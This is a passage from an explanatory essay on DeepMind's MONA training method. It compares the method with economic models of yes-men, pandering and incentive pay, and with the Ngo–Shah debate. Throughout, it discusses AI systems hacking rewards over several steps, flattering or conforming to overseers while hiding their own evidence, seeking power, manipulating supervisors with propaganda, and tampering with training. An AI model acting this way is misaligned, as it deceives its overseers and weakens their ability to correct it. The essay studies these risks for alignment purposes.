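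Another commenter on the blog post proposed a way to handle long records. A person would choose between two next steps after AI debaters argued about which was better. A debater might point out that an impressive step only rephrased a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier (a token is a word or part of a word). The person would be told to prefer steps that made sense to them, even if progress was slower. This comes closer to Byrnes's test than a simple yes or no, because it compares proposals. It still depends on the debaters raising the right context and on the useful proposal being among those compared.

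Chatbots offer a rough test of the objection about information. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Lindner told Filan that this is "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimise one response at a time. Asking the user what they meant is a type of response that is valuable only for the information it brings in.

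In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that ordinary ratings discourage clarifying questions. People usually rate a response after seeing only the conversation up to that point, so a complete answer may look better than a question, even if the answer rests on a guess about which sport the user means by "football". The researchers compared these ratings with ones that also took later turns into account. For the latter, they simulated the user's reply to the question and the model's next answer, then preferred whichever first response had led to the answers that different users wanted.

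They tested both methods with three fairly small language models on 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. Training on the later turns improved the match between the models' answers and the users' expected answers by 4–5%. In a further test, it made a model 3% more accurate at judging when to ask.

This gives Byrnes some support, since evaluators who don't see what a question leads to seem to undervalue it. But the gain was modest, the users were simulated, and the standard method, unlike MONA, doesn't specifically ask for a forecast of how useful a question will be. The user also knew the missing information, so a careful evaluator could have noticed the ambiguity in advance. The laser example is harder because the uncertainty is inside the AI.

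### Myopic training and myopic thinking

The worker at the Pearly Gates cares about exactly what training rewards and nothing else. Byrnes says he assumes this only for his argument about cost. Elsewhere in the article, he argues that the real AI would probably also have longer-term desires.

Myopic training doesn't guarantee an AI that cares only about its present step. A good auditor's expectations are somewhat accurate, so predicting what an email will lead to helps the AI predict what the auditor will think of it. Actions that the AI expects to turn out well therefore tend to score well in training, and the AI may come to want those good results for their own sake.

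Byrnes concedes that training would correct an AI that gave up approval now to gain something later. But as long as wanting the project to succeed also leads to well-rated proposals, training strengthens that desire. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an AI learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to act differently in new situations. Byrnes fears that a capable enough AI could one day face a conflict between its long-term desires and the auditor's approval. If it then did something irreversible, correction would come too late.

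Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He thinks training an AI for long-term goals makes it more likely to care about what happens after a training episode ends, even if the episodes are short. He wasn't writing about MONA, but MONA's overseer does reward single steps for their long-term usefulness.

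Farquhar and colleagues accept that short-sighted training can produce behaviour that holds together over a longer period. They give the example of language models, which learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. They also warn that if developers give a model a lasting character, it may pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

Supporters of the method make a more limited claim. In his exchange with Byrnes, Karnofsky said he hoped only that unintended behaviour might not appear if training didn't specifically reinforce it. Lindner gave Filan a similar answer about Ngo's 2020 objection to myopic training, arguing that the objection assumes a model that already plans far ahead and is trying to outwit its overseers, whereas MONA makes training less likely to produce such a model. This doesn't fully answer Byrnes, who describes how long-term desires could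 arise from ordinary, well-rated work. DeepMind's experiments, which used two-step tasks and a small grid, were not designed to measure how often that would happen.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an analysis of the motives that training may produce, describes an AI that cares only about the total reward credited to its current action. Under MONA that total is just the action's own score, so this AI would match the worker in Byrnes's thought experiment almost exactly. But the paper treats the case as an idealisation and doesn't predict that real systems will have such clear-cut motives.

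This affects how much work the overseer has to do. If an AI cared only about approval, the overseer would have to pick the useful email out of a million. If it also cared a little about the airplane, it would do some of the selecting itself, as an employee does. MONA allows this, because when options tie on approval, as with the trivial tests, the AI's other habits determine which it picks. A language model that has learned from a lot of human writing might well ask the bolt supplier a sensible question, because engineers usually do.

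Byrnes says his conclusions may not carry over to language models. He expects powerful AI to learn by reinforcement and by planning with a model of the world, roughly as he thinks people do, and much less by imitating text. Even for language models, good habits help only while useful and pointless proposals get similar scores. If a pointless proposal reliably looks better than a useful one, training will gradually remove those habits.

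Byrnes's two criticisms therefore can't both fully apply to the same AI. The more an AI cares about how the project turns out, the more it resembles an employee and the less its overseer has to do. But an AI that cares about the future also has its own reason to plan for it, and MONA's protection depends largely on the AI having no such reason.

### A different worker every day

Byrnes's worker has a false belief that no employee could hold for long. A more realistic parallel, which needs no false beliefs, is a firm that hires a different worker every day to continue the same project. Each worker reads the file left by the others and makes one proposal. The manager judges how useful it looks, pays the worker on that basis, and never hires the same person again. If the manager likes the proposal, the firm carries it out the next day.

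These workers know that the project will go on, but they have no financial stake in it. None of them would gain by disabling a sensor so that tomorrow's worker could exploit the blind spot. They wouldn't gain by leaving clear notes either, unless the manager valued clear notes. The firm could still complete a long project this way if the manager recognised which proposals would help later workers. If she didn't, each day's work might look fine while the project made no progress.

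A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues likened MONA to a standard model in economics. The model represents society in each period by a single agent, roughly a generation that is gone before the next one arrives. Each generation maximises its own welfare. It can predict what later generations will do, such as how they might undo its policies, but it doesn't value their welfare for its own sake. A planner, by contrast, maximises the sum of everyone's welfare, usually giving later generations less weight. That sum has the same form as the total reward in ordinary RL.

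The commenter noted that these models allow several kinds of conflict, including a prisoner's dilemma between generations, in which each does better by letting down the next. The daily workers can have the same problem. Suppose tidying the file takes time and lowers a worker's approval by 1 point, but improves the next worker's proposal enough to raise its approval by 3 points. If everyone tidies, each worker after the first is 2 points better off than if nobody does. But each worker scores 1 point more by not tidying, whatever the previous worker did, so nobody tidies.

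The manager can solve this by giving more than 1 extra point for a tidy file. MONA relies on the overseer to do the same. In a reply, the MONA team agreed that the economic model seemed related. It hoped for little conflict between the "generations", because the overseer is there to make long-term plans possible, but thought conflict could arise if the overseer was bad enough.

Other conflicts in the economic models have less bearing on pure MONA. A generation may want to constrain later generations, or prevent them from constraining the ones after them. A worker whose pay is already settled gains nothing from doing so. These conflicts become relevant if designers use a longer horizon, because the agent can then gain from how its later selves behave. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this creates complicated interactions, though they expect these to be less harmful than ordinary RL.

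The daily workers are different people, so one with a secret aim can't count on the next day's worker to share it. But an AI usually takes every step with the same underlying model. If training has left that model with a long-term aim, the aim will probably be there at every step, and the model could act at one step to help itself pursue the aim at the next, even without being rewarded for doing so. This is a reason to expect less protection from MONA than from a real change of staff.

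### Which parts of a job remain

MONA mostly removes the features of employment that connect a worker's present choice to later events. It removes them only in the sense that training gives no credit for them, so the model may still have picked up something like pride or caution from human writing.

| Feature of employment | Under MONA |
|---|---|
| Reputation | An overseer may trust an agent because of its history, but earlier steps got no credit for building that trust |
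| Career | No later promotion, bonus or review counts towards the present step |
| Fear of later blame | A step keeps its score if it turns out badly |
| Pride in the work | Finishing the project well adds nothing to the score of earlier steps |
| Wanting to impress the boss | Kept, for the step under review |
| Arguing for a proposal | Kept, if the overseer reads the agent's explanation |
| Knowing more than the boss | Kept, and likely to grow as the agent becomes more capable |
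| Learning from past verdicts | Kept, because each score changes how the agent behaves later |
| Immediate results | Kept, where the reward includes them |

An AI agent's lack of a career has advantages. An employee may spend years earning trust in order to abuse it, or start a project that only he can finish so that the firm can't dismiss him. Training with MONA gives an agent no reason to do either. But reputation and fear of blame also keep employees honest when the boss can't check what they say. An agent that wrongly claims not to know the laser safety rules loses nothing when the truth comes out a week later, so the overseer has to catch the false claim when the agent makes it.

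Employers can't choose how far ahead their staff care about consequences. Farquhar and colleagues think AI designers have finer control over how an agent relates to its future selves than anyone has over people. A designer could make an agent care about only the next five steps, which would restore a little of the ordinary employee's concern for what happens next and some of the incentive to plan a hack.

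## The objection that approval teaches people to please the boss

An agent trained with MONA has the same incentive as an ordinary employee to win its overseer's approval for the step under review. Economists have modeled how this incentive can affect people who know more than their superiors. In their models, the boss wants good advice and doesn't enjoy flattery, but she often doesn't get good advice because her subordinates gain more by agreeing with her than by informing her. These are models of people, so every step in applying them to MONA is an inference.

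### Two plans and a private signal

In this invented example, a boss must choose between plans A and B. She gives A a 70% chance of being the better plan and B a 30% chance. A worker investigates and finds evidence that only he can see, and it points to B. Evidence of this kind points to the better plan 80% of the time.

The evidence could favor B in two ways. Either B is best and the evidence is right (probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), or A is best and the evidence is wrong (probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). B is therefore best with probability 0.24/0.38, or about 63%. If the boss could see the evidence, she would choose B.

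But she sees only the worker's proposal, and she scores it by how likely she thinks it is to be the best plan. If she gives his opinion no weight, A scores 70% and B scores 30%. If she instead believes that he always proposes the plan his evidence favours, proposing B raises her estimate for B to 63%, but proposing A raises her estimate for A to 0.56/0.62, or about 90%. Either way, a worker who wants the highest score proposes A, even when his evidence favours B. Once the boss realises this, she learns nothing from his proposals and approves A because of her own 70% estimate.

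A worker who followed the evidence would be right 80% of the time, while one who always proposes A is right 70% of the time, which the boss could have managed without him. Even a slight leaning toward A by the boss causes the problem. If she gave A only a 55% chance of being right, honest proposals would score about 83% for A and 77% for B, so he would still propose A. If she gave A more than an 80% chance, A would remain more likely to be right even after evidence for B, and his agreement would do no harm.

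The result changes if the worker can prove what he found, for instance with test results that the boss can reproduce. Once she has seen the proof, B scores 63% and A scores 37%, so he proposes B. But he may prefer not to show it, because A still scores 70% if he proposes it without proof and she doesn't wonder why. Proof therefore works best when she insists on it, which requires her to know that he has evidence and to hold his silence against him. A worker with evidence for A would show it and score 90%, so she can infer that a silent one has evidence for B and mark his proposal of A down to 37%.

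### When the boss's opinion is the only yardstick

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) gives the standard model of this behaviour. A firm wants to know some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can estimate it more accurately by working harder, but the firm has to give him a reason to do so. His boss has her own rough estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about the number than these two estimates, she can reward the worker only for coming close to hers, as the economist Robin Hanson explains in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias.

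This works while he has no idea what she thinks. Her estimate is the true number plus an error that he can't predict, so his best guess at her estimate is also his best guess at the truth, and harder work brings him closer to both. It works less well once he can learn something about her opinion. Suppose his research points to 100 and office gossip suggests that she has 80 in mind. He will come closest to her estimate, on average, by reporting a number in between. She can't reverse the adjustment, because she doesn't know what gossip he has heard. Comparing several workers doesn't solve the problem either, because they then have a reason to find out what their colleagues think.

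Prendergast argues that workers want to conform because the firm has to give them a reason to make an effort, and shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay. As Prat (2005) summarises the result in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, the worker then reports honestly but makes as little effort as possible. The firm therefore has to choose between effort and honest reports. Prendergast also expects firms to centralise more decisions than they would if workers had no reason to conform.

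Hanson thinks Prendergast's model doesn't fit how bosses with yes-men behave. The model implies that a boss should hide her opinion until the last possible moment, but bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests they do this because they have bosses too, who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. If he is right, a firm can't solve the problem just by teaching managers to keep quiet, since many of them benefit from the agreement.

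Changing how the worker's performance is measured helps more. In de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, the worker gains only if the manager's final estimate, which draws on his report, comes close to the project's true value, so he has no reason to lean towards her opinion. She may still keep her opinion to herself, but for a different reason. If he knows that she is already well informed, his own research matters less and he may do less of it.

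Nyman and Cummins reach a related result in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, where employees competing for promotion make investment decisions that agree too much with a supervisor's preconceptions when she holds them strongly and little information arrives afterwards.

### Doing what the market expects

The audience can also be the stock market. *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) considers managers who care about their firm's current share price. These managers may follow investors' opinions about what the firm should do, even when their own information is better, because the share price is higher today if they choose the project that investors think is more likely to succeed. The model has two possible states of the world, two noisy signals and two decisions, so its form is much like the choice between plans A and B.

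Brandenburger and Polak show that the market's prejudice can survive no matter how many informed firms face a similar decision. They compare this with herding, in which profit-maximising firms copy one another. Herding also wastes information, but a firm that herds is at least trying to learn from what others did. Managers who maximise the share price use the available information strictly less efficiently than herding firms do.

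### Looking like an able employee

Prat studies an adviser who cares about his reputation for ability. Neither the adviser nor his principal knows whether he is able. He gets a private signal about the state of the world and either acts on it or ignores it. His reward is how strongly the principal then believes he is able, which represents his chances of keeping the job. Prat compares a principal who sees only whether the action succeeded with one who also sees the action itself.

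In Prat's numerical example the adviser is as likely to be able as not, and the two states of the world are equally likely. To make it concrete, call the states boom and slump, and let the adviser recommend either expansion or caution. An able adviser always recognises a coming boom, but when a slump is coming his signal is no better than a coin toss. A less able adviser has a coin toss in both cases. If the principal sees the recommendation and expects him to follow his signal, she will reach these beliefs about the chance that he is able:

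| Recommendation | If a boom follows | If a slump follows |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Caution | 0 | 1/2 |

Recommending expansion never makes the agent look worse than recommending caution, and in a boom it makes him look much better, so he recommends it regardless of his signal. He is right half the time, and the principal learns nothing about his ability. If she sees only whether he succeeded or failed, she puts the probability that he has high ability at 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. (Prat's paper prints 2/5 for a failure, but its own assumptions give 1/3, and the argument works with either.) He then looks better when he is right, so he follows his signal and succeeds 5/8 of the time.

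Seeing what the adviser recommends hurts his boss because one recommendation is much stronger evidence of ability than the other. If able advisers also recognised a slump at least three-quarters of the time, he would follow his signal even with her watching. Bengt Holmström's rule is that more information about a worker never hurts the boss. Prat's finding is an exception, which arises when the boss and adviser can't sign a long-term contract tied to results.

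Information about consequences has the opposite effect because, as Prat writes, "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." Prat extends the model to cases where the principal may not learn how things turned out. For example, a health reform's provisions are public at once, but its effects take years to appear. The more likely the principal is to see the consequences, the more of the action she can safely observe.

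Prat finds some support for his model in a 1992 comparison of American investment funds by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. Pension funds did worse than mutual funds on their share investments. Companies' treasury departments watch pension managers closely and have them explain their strategies, while investors in mutual funds mostly look at yearly returns. But the two kinds of fund differ in other ways, and Lakonishok and colleagues offered close monitoring as only one possible explanation.

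The adviser in this model does what an able person would be expected to do, which sometimes means contradicting the boss, so he isn't really a yes-man. One reader of Hanson's post doubted that yes-men were common. This reader had mostly worked in places where it was fashionable to disagree with management, partly because technical staff wanted to look cleverer than the "suits". An employee who disagrees for that reason is still saying what an audience will reward.

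### Recommending what the boss will accept

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes a worker who has no reputation to protect and knows exactly what each project is worth. He wants to choose a good project, and he and the boss gain equally from whichever one goes ahead. Their interests differ only in that approving neither project has some value for her and none for him.

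In the example that opens the paper, project 1 is worth either 1 or 7, and project 2 is worth either 4 or 6, with equal chances. If the worker always recommended the better project, the boss could infer that project 1 was worth 7 whenever it was recommended, and that project 2 was worth 5 on average whenever it was recommended. If her fallback were worth 5.25 to her (a value chosen here for illustration), she would accept project 1 and refuse project 2. A worker who saw that project 1 was worth 1 and project 2 was worth 4 would then recommend project 1, because he would gain 1 from it and nothing from a refused project 2.

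The worker and the boss can still settle into a pattern in which his recommendations convey some information. When project 1 is worth 1 and project 2 is worth 4, he recommends project 1 with a probability of 40%, although both would gain more from project 2. In all other cases he recommends the better project. The boss always accepts project 1 and accepts project 2 a quarter of the time. This leaves the worker indifferent in the first case, since a sure gain of 1 is worth the same as a one-in-four chance of 4. Because he now recommends project 2 less often when it is worth only 4, its average value when recommended rises from 5 to 5.25, just enough for the boss to accept it sometimes.

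The boss gets 5.7 on average from this arrangement, but she would get 6 if she let the worker choose without asking her. If her fallback were worth more than 5.5, she would refuse everything he recommended and his knowledge would be wasted. The worker panders towards project 1 even though its average value is lower, 4 against 5. He does this because the boss judges a project by how good it looks once he has recommended it over the alternative, and project 1 then looks excellent.

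The problem would disappear if the boss could see the value of the project the worker recommends. In this example, she could also solve it by committing in advance to the same acceptance rates. The worker would then have no need to make project 2 look more credible and could recommend honestly. In the general model, where values vary continuously, even the best advance commitment usually leaves some pandering.

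### Which mechanisms survive under MONA

Myopic training does most to remove the mechanism Prat describes. The adviser protects his reputation because the principal may later keep or replace him, but under MONA no later decision counts towards the reward for the present step. Heath notes that without myopic training, an agent could exploit approval by planning over many steps to influence it.

But the career in Prat's model only explains why the adviser is rewarded according to the principal's opinion of him. The mathematics would be the same if she paid him on the spot according to that opinion. An overseer who gives a step a high score because it looks like the work of a capable agent is also giving an immediate reward for seeming capable. Designers can tell overseers to score only how useful the step is, though people may find it hard to judge that separately from how capable the agent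 seems.

The mechanisms described by Prendergast and by Brandenburger and Polak work even if people don't care about the future. Prendergast's worker gains now by agreeing with the manager, and Brandenburger and Polak's manager gains from today's share price. Prendergast also assumes that nobody later learns anything better to judge the worker's report by. MONA deliberately creates a similar condition by keeping later results out of the score.

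A firm can escape Prendergast's problem by paying a flat wage, but MONA's designers can't do the same, because an agent learns nothing if the overseer gives every step the same score. The other remedy, hiding the boss's opinion, also works less well in training. Even if the overseer never states a view, each score reveals a little about what she favours, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to thousands of scores.

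The comparison with Che and colleagues' model is less favourable to MONA than it first looks. Their worker panders without caring about the future, so myopia doesn't stop him. He does care about the project's real value, so he still recommends project 2 when it is enough better. An agent driven only by approval would recommend whichever project scored higher, however much less it was worth. A fixed scoring rule commits the overseer in advance, which helps the boss in the example, but this remedy also relies on the worker wanting the better project to be chosen.

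MONA has one clear advantage over a firm here because its designers can decide what an agent must submit with each proposal. They can require test output, calculations or source documents, and instruct the overseer to give a low score when these are missing. This turns some of the agent's private information into evidence the overseer can check. It doesn't help when the agent can't demonstrate what it knows, such as a pattern it has picked up from millions of examples, or when the overseer can't tell sound evidence from a persuasive imitation.

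### Sycophancy in language models

Language models show a similar behaviour, which researchers call sycophancy: telling people what they probably want to hear, even at the expense of the truth. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a case where human ratings fail to capture what the designers wanted.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews how researchers have measured sycophancy in AI models. In early work, Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues then studied five AI assistants, looking for answers that matched the user's views, gave way to the user on matters of fact or copied the user's mistakes. Newer tests separate forms of the behaviour. SYCON Bench, from 2025, measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position when a user keeps pressing. ELEPHANT measures whether a model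 protects users' self-image.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three such tests to track sycophancy through the stages of a model's training. In one, SycEval, a model answers a question and then faces a rebuttal. Switching from a correct answer to a wrong one counts as regressive sycophancy, and switching from a wrong answer to a correct one counts as progressive sycophancy.

The distinction also applies to the worker with two plans. In 100 such decisions, his evidence points to B about 38 times. By proposing A anyway, he gives up the right plan 24 times and avoids the wrong one 14 times. The net loss is ten decisions, so he is right 70% of the time instead of 80%. A rate of regressive sycophancy therefore doesn't measure how much deference lowers accuracy overall, because a boss or user who objects is sometimes right.

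*Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model defers, not just whether it does. This suits Prendergast's theory well, since a yes-man whose research suggests 100 and whose boss believes 80 will usually report a number in between. A test that looked only for complete reversals would miss this.

These measurements are relevant to MONA because, as Lindner pointed out, ordinary chatbot training already resembles it. Short-sighted training on approval clearly hasn't prevented sycophancy, but it is less certain how far approval causes it. The usual explanation is that raters prefer agreeable answers, though the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* disputes this. The manner developers train into a model may matter too. An article in *Nature* in April 2026 reported that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A model could also learn deference from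 human writing, where people often agree out of politeness. It would then be somewhat deferential before MONA training began, and the overseer would have to discourage the habit.

The comparison between a sycophantic chatbot and a yes-man is also imperfect. In many tests the user states an opinion outright, while Prendergast's worker has to guess the boss's opinion. None of the four models covers praise of the boss's character, which a chatbot may offer a user, because the bosses in them want only useful information. Human overseers who like praise would give an AI another incentive to please them, beyond those that economists found.

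### How serious is the problem that MONA leaves?

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, since a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step. They recommend combining MONA with other methods, such as scalable oversight, which aims to help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone. In MONA's defence, they argue that single-step reward hacking in general, including sycophancy, is often easier to detect and prevent than a multi-step scheme if the steps are small enough.

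This is persuasive for crude flattery, but a conformist proposal may contain nothing to detect. When the worker proposes plan A, the boss sees the plan she expected. It contains no error, and she is right to think it reasonable given what she knows. But the proposal leaves out the evidence for plan B, and making the step smaller doesn't reveal it.

Designers can still look for conformity across many proposals. The worker's evidence should lead him to B 38% of the time, so a record of nothing but A would be suspicious. Designers can also give an agent the same problem twice, changing only the opinion attributed to the overseer, and see whether its proposal changes. DeepMind's team ran this kind of test by swapping the nationalities on loan applications. It works even if nobody knows the right answer. Such tests take little effort because the behaviour takes only one step, which supports the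 claim that conformity is easier to catch than a long scheme. However, changing the overseer's opinion would not reveal a preference that the agent had learned from its scores and applied regardless of the opinion it was shown.

The danger from conformity also seems limited. A worker who always proposes the boss's favourite adds nothing, but the boss does no worse than she would have alone. But if a project depended on getting ten independent choices like the one between A and B right, a team that followed the evidence would succeed about 11% of the time and a team of yes-men about 3%. That is a large drop in performance, but it comes from plans that the boss understood and would have chosen herself, whereas a multi-step scheme can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

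This reassurance doesn't apply to an agent that learns to change the overseer's mind. If confident wording or selected facts lead her to rate a bad plan above her own favourite, she ends up worse off than she would be without the agent. MONA doesn't remove the incentive for this either, and the damage then depends on how much a single approved step can do.

Prat's remedy for conformity is the fear of failure, which would require rewards to depend on outcomes. Liang and colleagues proposed something similar for language models in 2025, showing evaluators the simulated results of an AI's answer before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues reject this for future systems with superhuman abilities, because feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking. They would rather keep results out of the overseer's judgement and deal with flattery in other ways.

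## The dispute over whether the evaluator should see results

Under MONA, the overseer must score an action without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this rules out several automatic ways of scoring the steps of an AI's work. One is to have a program finish a maths problem many times from a given step and score the step by how often the answer is right. A well-known result in economics suggests that the rule is wasteful, because it implies that someone judging an agent should use almost any information about what the agent did.

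### The case for using every signal

Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, studied a principal who can't see how hard an agent works. She sees only a result, which depends partly on his effort and partly on luck, and she has to decide in advance what to pay for each possible result. A fixed wage gives him no reason to work. Pay that rises steeply with results gives him a reason, but it also exposes him to luck, which he dislikes. If the principal herself doesn't mind risk, the best compromise satisfies

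1/u′(w) = λ + μ·f_a/f

- w is the pay for a particular result, and u′(w) is the extra satisfaction the agent would get from one more dollar. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more, so 1/u′(w) rises with pay.
- λ is the same for every result and is high enough for the agent to accept the job.
- μ is also the same for every result. It is positive if effort costs the agent something, and it is larger when effort is harder to bring about.
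- f is the probability of the result if the agent makes the intended effort, and f_a is how fast that probability changes as he works harder. The ratio f_a/f is positive for results that extra effort makes more likely and negative for results that it makes less likely.

Pay therefore depends on how strongly a result suggests that the agent worked. In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. With his numbers, λ is 0.5, μ is 0.125 and the average running time is 0.5. If the machine breaks down at once, f_a/f is −2 and the repairman gets about 0.06. If it runs for the average time, the ratio is 0 and he gets 0.25. If it runs twice that long, the ratio is 2 and he gets about 0.56.

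If the principal can also find out which part failed, and the repairman had no control over that part, the principal should pay him more for the same running time. Holmström proved a general rule, now called the informativeness principle, that a further signal improves the contract unless the existing signals already contain everything it could reveal about the agent's action. Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use.

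Holmström illustrates the exception with burglary insurance in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). A customer can make a break-in less likely by taking precautions, but these don't affect how much a burglar takes once inside. The size of the loss adds no evidence about the precautions beyond the break-in itself, so the customer should pay a fixed amount towards any loss and the insurer should cover the rest. Holmström also notes that if useful information arrives late, the best pay scheme will delay payment until it does.

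The principle doesn't quantify a signal's value, and a weak signal may cost more to collect than it brings in. The original proof also uses a mathematical shortcut, which assumes that the agent compares the intended effort only with slightly more or slightly less. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle may fail when this shortcut isn't valid, such as when the agent's real temptation is to do no work at all. But it also proves that a signal informative across the whole range of effort levels has value except in rare numerical coincidences.

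Applying the principle to MONA would suggest that an overseer who ignores results throws information away, but that is an inference from a different situation. Holmström's principal can't see what the agent did, while MONA's overseer can read the action itself. If an AI sends an email, the overseer learns nothing more from the reply about what the email said. The overseer may learn whether sending it was a good idea, but Holmström's principal doesn't need that kind of information, because she already knows which action she wants and only has to get the agent to take it.

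Results could still reveal what the AI knew. Holmström extended his model to an agent who learns something about the task before acting, and found that informative signals remain worth using in all but exceptional cases. An AI that proposes a plan it knows will probably fail is in a similar position. Each proposal may look fine, but the results over many projects would be suspiciously bad. This is the strongest argument from economics against MONA's rule.

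### When a measure deserves little weight

The informativeness principle comes from a model in which the agent chooses only how hard to work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers agents who also choose how to divide their effort between tasks. In an example from Holmström's lecture, an employee makes sales, which the firm can count exactly, and also affects the firm's reputation, which it can hardly measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a commission on sales draws effort away from the firm's reputation. If time on one task comes entirely at the expense of the other, and the firm needs both but can't measure its reputation at all, the best commission on sales is zero, and the firm relies on the work people do without extra pay.

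Holmström credits a related model to George Baker's work in 1992. Here the firm has one measure, and the agent can raise it either by doing the work or by manipulating the figures. Suppose, with costs invented for illustration, that e units of real work cost the agent e²/2 and m units of manipulation cost him c·m²/2. The measure is e + m, but the firm values only e. If it pays a commission of α per measured unit, he does α units of work and α/c units of manipulation. The total gain after costs is

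α − α²/2 − α²/(2c)

which is highest when α = c/(1 + c). If manipulation costs as much as work (c = 1), the best commission is 0.5. If it costs a ninth as much, the best commission falls to 0.1, and even then 90% of the measured result is fake.

This gives MONA's designers a good reason to distrust results, if a capable AI can corrupt a measurement far more easily than it can do the work. But the best weight in this model reaches zero only when manipulation takes no effort. The same calculation applies to approval, which an agent can also distort, as Prendergast's yes-men do. A designer has to compare how easily the agent can distort each one and how much harm each distortion would do. In Baker's model the only harm is wasted effort, whereas Farquhar and colleagues are worried about schemes that could be dangerous and that nobody would detect.

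### Ngo's argument that approval is already a judgement of results

Richard Ngo objected to myopic training in 2020 because he thought that judging actions without seeing their results had large disadvantages and little benefit. In one of his examples, an agent sends an email and a supervisor scores it. Under myopic training, she must decide at once whether the email was good. Under ordinary RL, she can give it zero, wait for the reply, and reward the agent once it is clear how things went. The training algorithm then assigns some of the credit to the email. Ngo made the same point about a start-up and about a speech, which is easier to judge after seeing how the audience reacts. He also thought that AlphaGo would have arrived years or decades later if DeepMind had needed to understand the merit of each move before rewarding it.

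Ngo accepted that plans lasting decades have to be scored on forecasts, because nobody can wait for the results. But he argued that using forecasts doesn't remove the danger that an agent learns to seek power. Suppose an agent earns points for collecting berries. Ordinary RL may teach it to acquire power and resources, because these help it collect more berries. If a supervisor instead approves of whatever she expects to lead to more berries, and her forecasts are right, she will approve of acquiring power and resources too.

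He backed this up with a piece of mathematics. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. If s′ is the next state, an ordinary RL agent will learn the same behaviour from the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ·(the highest approval available in s′)

In the earlier example about writing tests, thorough tests earned an approval of 0.8 and the program that followed earned 0.5, while trivial tests earned 0.6 and their program earned 1.0. With no discounting, the converted reward is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for thorough tests and 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 for trivial ones. Adding the later rewards of 0.5 and 1.0 gives totals of 0.8 and 0.6, so ordinary RL now favors thorough tests, as MONA does. Ngo took this to mean that short-sighted training is not safer in itself, and that any benefit must come from what the supervisor puts into the scores.

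As he acknowledged, the equivalence holds only if the agent can't interfere with its training. Suppose trivial tests let the agent raise its later reward to 1.5, when the conversion had assumed 1.0. The total for trivial tests under ordinary RL becomes 1.1, so the agent prefers them again, while under MONA they still earn 0.6. MONA was designed for this case. Ngo thought the case mattered less than it seems, because an agent would be unlikely to discover by accident how to tamper with its training code, and one that found a way would probably have wanted to tamper already.

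Ngo took the manipulation of human supervisors more seriously. In his example, an AI writes a bestseller one paragraph at a time, and the finished book will contain propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book. If she predicts it in enough detail, she in effect reads the propaganda, and it may win her over. Predicting in less detail would protect her from this manipulation but leave her unable to judge other plans that depend on details. An AI building a rocket, for example, may have to make particular nuts and bolts months before anyone uses them, and a supervisor can reward it for making the right ones only if she can foresee what they are for. Ngo thought that forecasts good enough for supervising the rocket's construction would probably also be good enough to reproduce the propaganda.

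### Shah's answers

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed with much of this in the discussion that followed. He accepted that myopic training needn't produce an AI that thinks only about the present, and that perfect approval could be turned into a perfect reward. But he saw no reason to convert it, because the agent can already learn from approval which action was good, and after the conversion it would have to work this out again.

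Like Christiano, Shah argued mainly that errors in approval do less harm than errors in a reward. He pointed to a boat-racing program that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring its actions would not have approved of the circling. Similarly, a supervisor who saw an agent trying to take over the world to get more berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo replied that a supervisor who can notice an unauthorised grab for power can also penalise it under ordinary RL. Shah agreed, but thought that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

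This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about how people judge actions. Ngo thought people naturally judge by outcomes, while Shah thought they mostly follow habits and rules of thumb and predict consequences only in unfamiliar situations. For example, most people don't work out the consequences before they reject killing one person to give their organs to five others. If Shah is right, approval can reflect objections to a plan's method as well as a forecast of its results. The supervisor in the berry example may object to seizing a neighbour's land however many berries it would bring. But this helps only with methods she can recognise as objectionable.

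Shah's answers on two other points fit less well with MONA as his team later designed it. Ngo had complained that the supervisor can't see even the medium-term effects of an action. Shah replied that she could watch the whole episode before judging each action separately. Ngo objected that if a series of actions manipulated her into thinking the final state was wonderful, she would go back and approve every action in the series, and training would then reinforce the manipulation much as ordinary RL does. The MONA paper adopts the stricter rule that the evaluator judges actions without seeing their results, which is consistent with Ngo's objection.

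Shah also conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than herself would probably have to focus on consequences. He expected to avoid this by making the overseer more capable than the agent, for instance by having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The MONA paper sets a more ambitious goal, which is to train agents that go beyond what their overseers could do while the overseers still understand each step. Ngo's doubts came close to questioning whether such agents can be very capable.

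### Foreseeing the result but not the route

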